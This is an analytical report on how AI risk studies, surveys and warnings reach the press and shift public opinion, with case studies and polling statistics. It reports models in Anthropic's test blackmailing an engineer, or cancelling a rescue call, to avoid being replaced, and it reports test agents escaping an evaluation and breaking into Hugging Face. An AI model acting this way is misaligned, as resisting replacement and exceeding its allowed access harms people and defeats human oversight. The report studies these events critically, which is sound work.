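Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into types, and one article could include several types.

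| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 of the articles collected, or less than 3%. This is evidence against the complaint that talk of doomsday crowds out present harms, at least by number of articles. However, a front-page story about extinction may reach more people than ten short items about privacy.

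The percentages are rough because GPT-4o's labels often differed from those of the human coders, and about 15% of the 1,060 effects checked were in a clearly wrong category. Paywalls and dead links also kept the researchers from retrieving most of the articles they had identified, so the sample overrepresents free news sites.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries and uses a different list of risks. Its articles were gathered by the same method and from the same period, so the results aren't independent confirmation. In the United States, 20% of articles on AI's negative effects mentioned failures and limits of AI systems, a category that includes both extinction and a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. How prominent "AI safety" appears in the news therefore depends heavily on what the category includes.

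Socioeconomic and environmental harms, a single category in this study, appeared in 45% of the South African articles but only 25% of the Israeli ones. The share of articles mentioning malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, ranged from 31% in the United States to 39% in Australia.

American outlets also differed by political leaning. Articles in right-wing outlets were more likely than those in left-wing outlets to mention malicious use (43% compared with 36%) and discrimination or toxic content (36% compared with 25%), but less likely to mention socioeconomic and environmental harms (26% compared with 37%). The outlets also reported different dangers within the same category. Discrimination in right-wing outlets often meant chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and on a wrongful arrest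 after a face recognition error. Coverage of system failures concentrated on extinction and loss of control in right-wing outlets, and on unreliable products in left-wing ones.

In the 27-country sample, existential risk likewise appeared more often in right-wing outlets (9.1%) than in left-wing ones (6.8%). The most striking figure, 23% in right-wing outlets in Oceania, comes from very few articles and would be consistent with three out of 13 mentioning the risk.

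A region's news may also sound worried about AI because its news is negative in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, from outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Language models rated about 33% of the North American articles on AI as negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But 41% of the North American articles on other subjects were negative, so coverage of AI there was somewhat less negative than the rest of the news.

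North American articles on AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman controlled for each article's tone. That adjustment probably removes too much, since an article about a danger is negative partly because of its subject. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence that North American journalists aren't unusually hard on AI.

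Neither research team recorded whether an article drew on a study. Their results show which risks people read about, but not whether the most-studied risks get the most coverage. To find out, coders would have to note what prompted each article, such as a new paper, a company announcement, an accident or a public statement.

### From paper to press release

Studies that reach the news often do so through a press release. In a 2014 article in the medical journal BMJ, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if its claims went further than the paper's.

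| Exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers more direct than the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore present before any journalist started writing. The study doesn't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration from press releases, because an ambiguous paper could mislead the press officer and the reporter separately. But the differences are very large, and copying is the simplest explanation. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so a scientist who insists on an accurate release probably loses little publicity.

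Similar mistakes are easy to make with AI studies. UC Merced itself misreported Menon and Zhang's survey on job loss in a photo caption. Assuming that a model will do in ordinary use what it did in an artificial test is the nearest equivalent to applying mouse results to people.

Unlike most of Sumner's health studies, much AI research first appears as a preprint, posted online before other scientists have reviewed it. Reviewers often make authors tone down their claims, and with a preprint that may happen only after the news coverage is over. But anyone can read a preprint in full on the day it appears, so reporters can check the press release against it and critics can respond within hours. Preprints could make the news more or less accurate, depending largely on whether reporters have time to check.

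Company blog posts are more worrying because the company may have built the system, run the test and written the summary, and it has a commercial interest in how the result sounds. Reporters in a hurry may have little other information. In the Reuters Institute's interviews, one British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some journalists firmly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly.

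Sumner's method would work for AI companies that publish a long technical report alongside a blog post. Researchers could check whether the post makes stronger claims than the report, and whether news coverage makes stronger claims than the post. They would still miss any exaggeration in the report itself unless someone outside the company repeated its tests.

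## Case studies of AI research that became news

Few AI papers get any press coverage, but some become widely known. In 2018, three companies improved their face-analysis software after an audit showed that it often misjudged darker-skinned women. Since then, surveys of AI researchers, a test in which chatbots resorted to blackmail and a small study of essay writers' brain activity have made headlines. Evidence of what changed afterwards is by far the strongest for the audit, because researchers repeated it.

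### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research, so Gebru was testing her own employer's product.

Lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two existing collections of test photos, which could hide errors on everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the rest "darker". The table shows how often each product got a person's sex wrong.

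| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Overall, the products were right 88% to 94% of the time, so a company could have advertised respectable accuracy while its software misjudged a third of darker-skinned women. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the errors, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately. Its portraits were of good quality, and its members had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it got 23.8% of darker-skinned women wrong.

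The three companies received a copy of the paper without company names in December 2017 so that they could respond before publication. On 9 February 2018, the New York Times reported the results under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". The published paper named the companies and came out alongside a video and a website.

In August 2018, researchers repeated the audit with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. For each product, they calculated the difference between its highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

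| Company | In the 2018 paper? | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies in the original paper had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so the case for an effect doesn't rest on timing alone. Its size is harder to establish:

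effect of being named = improvement at the named companies − improvement at companies nobody named

How much Amazon's and Kairos's systems had changed is unknown, because nobody had tested them in 2017. They may have been improving too, from an even worse start. The paper also contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the set of photographs, so some of the other companies' improvement could be specific to official portraits.

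Press coverage may not have been the main cause either. IBM's updated results were ready when the study came out, so IBM had started work before any newspaper wrote about it. The prospect of bad publicity may have been enough to prompt that work. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the second audit found a rate of 17%. IBM had counted only cases where its software was more than 99% confident, while the auditors had counted every guess. In the first audit, the software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so leaving out doubtful cases would have removed many of the likely mistakes on that group.

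Amazon disputed the second audit when it came out in January 2019. According to the technology site VentureBeat, the company said that its internal tests of a newer version had found no difference in accuracy across ethnicities, and that the researchers hadn't made clear what level of confidence they had required. In *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition* (2019), Matt Wood, then general manager for AI at Amazon Web Services, called the paper and the news article about it misleading. He argued that they had used facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex or age, as a proxy for facial recognition, which matches one face to another. The New York Times headline had already confused the two in 2018, and the technology think tank ITIF complained in its *Note to Press* (2019) that virtually all coverage of the second audit had done the same.

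The critics were right about the terms, but facial recognition itself turned out to have similar disparities. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated 189 facial recognition algorithms, covering most of the industry. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, the software wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm.

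Over the next two years, campaigners and politicians used the findings to argue for restrictions, and several American cities regulated or banned facial recognition. In June 2020, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of the technology to the police. Those decisions came during mass protests over racism and after a long campaign by civil rights groups, so it is impossible to say how much the 2018 paper contributed. One unwelcome consequence was that IBM, trying to make its software fairer, assembled a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose owners had never agreed to that use.

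The improvement in the software is well documented. It shows that a study can change what companies do, but it isn't evidence that the public became more aware of bias, since the companies could have done the same if only their customers and a few reporters had been paying attention.

### The 5% chance of extinction

AI Impacts, the group that tested short arguments on the American public, also surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

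That summary left out disempowerment, which is a broader outcome than extinction. It also presented a median as a collective opinion. A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents answered 5% or less and at least half answered 5% or more. It would be 5% if everyone had given that answer, but also if researchers were deeply divided, with just under half answering zero, just under half answering 50% and the few others answering 5%.

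Some of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of someone who already feared extinction, and that some required respondents to assume machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

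Dietterich's refusal illustrates a problem with the sample. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% answered. If people who find the question silly are less likely to respond, the median will be too high. Suppose that for every ten people who answered, another two would have answered below 5% but declined. Adding them would reduce the share answering 5% or more from 50% to 42%, and the median would fall. The median could also be too low, if worried researchers are too busy or too discouraged to fill in surveys. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who didn't respond to her own invitation, suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

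AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI a main concern, and critics suspected this had influenced the questions. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' views were more varied than people assume. She thought it worth knowing whether most researchers regard the risk as a concern, and said at least one survey should ask. That seems fair, though it doesn't address Dietterich's other objection, that few respondents would have analysed the risk carefully before giving a number. The median of their guesses doesn't measure the risk, but it is evidence that the people who build AI don't all consider the idea absurd.

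### A differently worded survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team deliberately let respondents answer in their own words instead of asking for probabilities. They then read 3,718 answers and sorted them into categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

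| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | The one thing that worries you most |
| Main result | Median of 5% | 3.4% named existential risk |

O'Donovan and colleagues present their survey result as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in the media and in policy. In her public account of the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam did most of the sorting.

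UCL's survey can't support that answer, because UCL didn't ask researchers whether they were concerned about extinction. If 100 researchers all thought that AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of spreading widespread misinformation in elections, they might all name misinformation as their main worry. AI Impacts would then report a median of 5% and UCL would report that nobody mentioned extinction, although both had surveyed the same people. The two results are compatible, and the similarity between 5% and 3% is a coincidence.

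The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), and some of those answers would count as existential risk under AI Impacts' wording. Adding these to existential risk gives 10.4%, almost the same as malicious use. The true total is probably lower, because one answer could fall into several categories and a worry about alignment may concern ordinary mistakes. Karanam says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

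O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, about half that of the AI Impacts survey they criticise. This figure seems to include everyone who began the questionnaire, and the 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of the people invited. They acknowledge that respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Their results, published in March 2026, reflect researchers' views from mid-2024, a long delay in this field.

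Other results from the UCL survey help explain how both headlines could be true. About 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Someone who sees both could give a worrying probability in one survey and an optimistic opinion in another.

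The 5% figure may not have made the public more afraid, since half the Americans in AI Impacts' own poll already put the risk at 11% or more. The coverage may therefore have raised awareness by showing that experts take extinction seriously while reducing some people's concern.

### The blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic released the AI model Claude Opus 4, along with a long report on its safety. In one test, the model had access to a fictional company's emails, which implied that another AI system would soon replace Claude and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

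Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that the model had only two real options, to accept replacement or to try blackmail. It also quoted Anthropic's statement that the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself. At least one report therefore kept the main qualifications, unlike many of the health stories that Sumner and colleagues studied, although a reader who saw only a headline about blackmail would have missed those qualifications.

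A month later, Anthropic published a fuller study covering 16 models from several developers. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison reproduces the study's first chart, which shows how often five of the models resorted to blackmail in 100 attempts each.

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
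| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Someone who looked no further would not have known how the other 11 models behaved. The models differed in a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic itself called "highly unrealistic". An executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in an overheating server room, and the AI could cancel the call for help. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22%, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

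The main criticism of these tests is that they are artificial, and Anthropic conceded much of it. The researchers had deliberately removed every other way for the models to achieve their goals and put the important facts close together, which may have drawn attention to blackmail. They compared this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun seen early in a play must go off later. A language model trained on many stories might use the affair for blackmail only because the emails mention it.

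Whether that undermines the study depends on what the rates are supposed to show. How often AI systems blackmail people in practice is the product of two quantities:

frequency in use = how often such a situation arises × how often the model chooses harm when it does

The 96% is an estimate of how often Claude Opus 4 blackmails someone when placed in one particular scenario. If that situation arose once in every ten million uses, the model would blackmail someone about that often. Anthropic said in June 2025 that it knew of no real case of this kind, a statement that predates the security incidents of 2026. But the company concluded only that current safety training doesn't reliably prevent such behaviour. A contrived scenario can show that, just as a crash test can reveal a weak door even though few drivers hit a concrete block at a fixed speed.

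Two further results count against the idea that the models were just acting out a story. In the server-room scenario, Anthropic also tested a version that gave the AI no reason to want the executive dead, and excluded any model that cancelled the call more than 1% of the time in that version. The remaining models therefore cancelled it because of the conflict in the scenario rather than through carelessness. The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real, whereas a model playing along with an obvious fiction might do the reverse. This second result is weaker because nobody randomly assigned the model's beliefs, so some feature of an individual attempt could have led the model both to take the situation seriously and to choose blackmail.

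A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the New Yorker writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the test was to have something to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team member wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" and to make the risk salient to those who had never thought about it.

That aim doesn't make the results false, and Anthropic published the code so that others could check them. But researchers who want a striking result have a reason to keep adjusting a scenario until they get one. Willison noticed that a note on one change to the code read "better murder prompt". It isn't clear whether "better" meant more realistic or more likely to produce the behaviour. If it meant more likely to produce the behaviour, a high rate partly reflects the search for a scenario that would do so. Readers would then want to know how many milder scenarios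 the researchers tried and dropped.

The test got attention, but that doesn't show it influenced policymakers. To find out, someone would have had to ask a group of them to rank their priorities before and after hearing about the test.

### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

In June 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and her colleagues posted *Your Brain on ChatGPT* before peer review. They had divided 54 people into three equal groups to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while sensors on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 in each of the other groups.

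The study received enormous coverage for its size, and much of it suggested that ChatGPT damages the brain. On their website, the researchers asked people not to describe the findings with words such as "dumb" or "brain rot". They also warned that the sample was small and came from one area, and that the work hadn't yet been peer reviewed. Kosmyna told Time she had released the study early because she feared a policymaker would soon put the technology into kindergartens.

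The small sample, which critics often pointed to, weakens some findings more than others. If ChatGPT made no difference to people's ability to quote, a split as uneven as 15 to 2 in groups of 18 would occur only about three times in 100,000. The evidence that using ChatGPT leaves people worse at writing without it is much weaker, because only 18 participants came back for the fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had written unaided used it.

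The brain recordings are also easy to misread. Weaker connectivity during a task may only mean that a person is doing less of the work, as someone with a calculator does less arithmetic. To show lasting harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use ChatGPT or avoid it for months, then test both groups without it. On lasting harm, the headlines went further than the evidence, although the phrase "cognitive debt" in the paper's subtitle made the misreading easier.

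### Whom do demonstrations persuade?

In three of these cases, researchers showed an AI system, or a person using one, doing something worrying. Some people who fear AI doubt that such demonstrations can persuade many sceptics. They argue that a sceptic who understands the technology can examine any result, say that the system was bound to behave that way, and so see no reason to start worrying.

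A simple form of Bayes' rule shows when this reply is justified:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result if the fear is justified ÷ probability of the result if it isn't)

Suppose two people each put a 5% probability on AI being a serious danger, or odds of 1 to 19. The first thinks any chatbot in Anthropic's scenario would resort to blackmail 90% of the time, whether or not AI is a serious danger, because chatbots are trained on so many stories. The result is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change this person's mind. The second thinks a chatbot would do so 90% of the time if AI is a serious danger but only 9% of the time if it isn't. The result is 10 times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 10 to 19 and this person's probability should rise to about 34%.

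The first person's reply is respectable only if they would have predicted the result, since almost any behaviour seems obvious once it has been explained. Researchers could address this by asking people to write down a prediction before they see what happened. Only those who had predicted blackmail, rather than polite acceptance, could then consistently dismiss the result as inevitable.

Sceptics also doubt the threat for different reasons. Some don't believe that AI will become very capable, and a display of new abilities could change their minds. Others expect capable systems to behave well, and the blackmail test is relevant to them. Others accept that an AI might misbehave but trust companies and governments to keep it under control. No laboratory test can address that belief directly, because it concerns people and institutions. Only a real loss of control would be conclusive, and nobody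 can stage one safely.

The way a demonstration is set up also affects how persuasive it is. One sceptic in an online discussion of this argument said that he would never be impressed by an AI that pursued a goal it had been told to pursue, but that a natural example of an AI turning against its users would change his mind. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products on the task for which companies sold them, so nobody could say that the researchers had pushed the software into misbehaving. Amazon disputed the follow-up over definitions and confidence levels, but it couldn't call the situation contrived.

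The argument explains why informed sceptics may ignore a demonstration, but it goes too far if it implies that only people who doubted AI's abilities can be persuaded. Anthropic's team member had in mind people without an opinion, who have no position to defend and may never have heard of the problem. People who are already worried can also respond by acting on their concern. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, conversations with a chatbot increased signing mostly among people who already agreed with the cause.

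There is little direct evidence either way. Field's survey found that experts' views barely changed after they read about AI risk, but the passages contained arguments and scenarios, not test results. A proper experiment would ask people why they aren't worried about AI, then randomly assign them to see a demonstration of ability, a demonstration of bad behaviour or something unrelated. If the argument is right, each demonstration should mainly affect the people whose doubt it addresses, and those who trust institutions should hardly change their views.

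### Why four successes can't show a success rate

These four cases are in the news archives because they attracted attention. That makes them useful for learning how coverage happens, but useless for estimating how often it happens. The success rate would be:

success rate = studies that raised awareness ÷ all studies published as warnings

Because these four studies were chosen for their fame, they don't show how often published warnings about AI become news. Four successes would be a rate of 10% if researchers had published 40 such warnings, but 0.1% if they had published 4,000. A scientist deciding whether to spend two years on a study would want to know which rate is closer to the truth.

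These cases all became news, so they can't show why some studies get coverage and others don't. Each gave journalists something easy to repeat, such as a number, a well-known company or a threat of blackmail. But ignored papers may contain such details just as often, in which case the details don't explain the coverage. Testing this also requires examining the papers that were ignored.

Researchers could start with a list compiled before the coverage, such as every paper at the 2018 conference where Buolamwini and Gebru presented theirs. They could record each paper's features without knowing how the press had treated it, and then count the news stories. They would need many conferences, since a single one might produce only one or two famous papers. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as success, because all four studies made headlines but only the audit of face-analysis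 software was followed by a measured improvement in the problem it warned about.

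## What polls and search data show around major events

News of a letter signed by celebrities, a much-reviewed book or a serious accident can reach most of a country within days, which gives pollsters their best chance of measuring a change in opinion. They can do this by asking the same question before and after the event, but they rarely know in advance which question to ask. Ordinary samples are also too small to detect the change that a single text is likely to cause.

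### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The open letter calling for a pause in AI development came out on 22 March 2023. Twelve days later, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Without a result for the same question from before the letter, we can't tell whether the letter changed people's level of concern. But worry was already common in January 2023, when Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans were worried about AI as an existential threat and only 60% had heard of ChatGPT or similar systems, according to AI Impacts' collection of surveys.

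On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement by AI scientists and company leaders that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. When YouGov (2023) repeated its question on 20 November, 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned, three points fewer than in April. There is no sign of a rise, and the fall may not be real, because sampling error alone could explain a difference of about 2.3 points, and somewhat more after allowing for YouGov's weighting.

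The American result is compatible with British polling, which seems to show the opposite. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden 10-point increase, after six years of tracking, in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival, and linked it to the statement and the resulting headlines. The British series began long before ChatGPT, so its increase includes the effect of everything that happened in the chatbot's first months, while the American series began after most of that had happened. The British question also asked people to pick the main threats, so it measured salience more than concern.

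AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) drew on about 28 surveys from that year and concluded that concern about AI was high, but that fewer than 1% of Americans considered it the most important political issue. When pollsters asked about several threats together, people worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics than about AI.

American concern then declined. In a YouGov poll of 1,110 adults conducted between 27 November and 3 December 2024, 36% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, according to MarketingProfs. That was seven points lower than a year earlier, a fall too large to be sampling error. If the letter and the statement had raised concern in 2023, at least some of that effect had worn off.

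### A scenario, a book and a lawsuit

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development until people lose control of them. YouGov (2025) polled Americans about AI that March and again in the middle of the year. Between the two polls, the share concerned about AI ending the human race rose, as did the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell. Growing pessimism about AI in general should have raised all three, so news about catastrophe in particular may have made a difference. But *AI 2027* wasn't the only such news, since Anthropic published its blackmail test in May.

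Two other polling series cover the same months less well. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that Americans increasingly thought AI was having a negative impact on the world, but its polling started in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, so it has no earlier baseline. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, but someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and frightened in 2025 would have given the same answer both times.

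Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed in September 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues suspected that such a stark title would attract attention and then put people off. Quinnipiac University ran polls before and after the book came out, though they were not closely timed to its publication. Each time, it asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives.

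| Poll | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The April figures come from Quinnipiac University (2025). The 11-point rise over the following year is one of the largest in any AI poll since 2023. Much of it seems to reflect people making up their minds, because the share without an opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good by only four. The book about extinction could have contributed, but other causes also had time to affect opinion over those 11 months, and worry about jobs is at least as good an explanation. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Gallup (2026) also found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% to 79%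 in a year.

Search data can show more precisely when public interest changed, because people search on the day something catches their interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, even around the pause letter, the extinction statement and the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as newspapers reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, were suing OpenAI.

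Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that one family's loss interested the public in regulation when years of warnings about extinction had not. The timing fits, and few other events could explain the interest. New European Union rules for AI models took effect on 2 August that year, several weeks too early. Still, a low line on a search chart is weaker evidence than it looks. Search charts usually show each term as a share of the highest point on the chart, so a burst of interest in one term can make the others look flat. People who had heard about the pause letter may also have searched for "Elon Musk AI letter" rather than "AI extinction". And people can worry without searching for anything, as YouGov's respondents evidently did in 2023.

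### The attack, the resignation and the essay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the heads of rival companies endorsed its call to slow down.

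These warnings reached far more people than an essay normally does. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a very large audience.

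The effect on opinion is less obvious. In the same poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. The figure for Quinnipiac's harm question fell slightly, from 55% in March to 53% in September, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as little changed. That may be because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, which a break-in at a technology company hardly affects. Answers to questions about risk itself may have changed more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in Britain during a week of warnings.

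In September, 55% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Not all of this support can be credited to Amodei. In May, before the attack on Hugging Face, 71% of Americans already thought AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, the figure was 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Different organisations ran the polls, so the lower figure isn't good evidence that concern fell, and it gives no evidence that concern rose.

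The summer's news about runaway agents did not make such agents people's main fear. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI would act by itself to harm people, but even more worried about misuse.

Some Americans also doubted that AI leaders meant their warnings of human extinction. In a poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September, about half of Americans thought the leaders believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Nature's editors had made a similar accusation in 2023. This suspicion may matter less for university researchers than for companies, but the pollster, Public First, asked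 only about AI leaders.

The clearest change in 2026 is that liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and stood at 44% among conservatives. If warnings persuaded people by their content alone, concern would probably have risen at least a little in both groups. Donald Trump dismissed the warnings, and his supporters may have followed his lead while his opponents reacted against it. The comparison can't confirm this, because it covers three years and doesn't show when liberals became more worried.

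### How small a change can a poll detect?

Reuters/Ipsos questioned 1,277 people in September and gave a margin of error of 3 points. The rise from 36% to 39% was also 3 points, which might seem just large enough to count. But that margin applies to a single poll. A comparison of two polls includes the sampling error of both:

margin for a change = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂)

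Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two results and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of people. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.038

The 3-point rise is within the margin of sampling error, which is 3.8 points and would be slightly larger with weighting. If opinion hadn't changed, two polls of this size would differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time. The result is equally consistent with no change and a rise of 6 points, so it provides very little evidence about whether the September warnings worked or failed.

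An ordinary study or essay has a much harder time showing up in a poll than Amodei's essay did. Suppose a text reaches 10% of adults, and that among those it reaches, the share who become more negative about AI exceeds the share who become less negative by 5 percentage points. AI Impacts' short arguments had about that effect. The change in the whole population is:

10% × 5% = 0.5%

A pollster would need to question about 145,000 people before the event and another 145,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change from 36%. That is more than 100 times as many as Reuters/Ipsos questioned. Even with two polls as large as YouGov's of April 2023, the estimated change would have a margin of error of nearly a point.

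With 1,277 people in each poll, the smallest change that a pollster would detect 80% of the time is about 5.4 points. The table shows how persuasive a text must be to cause a change that large.

| Share of adults reached | Net share of them who must change their minds |
|---|---|
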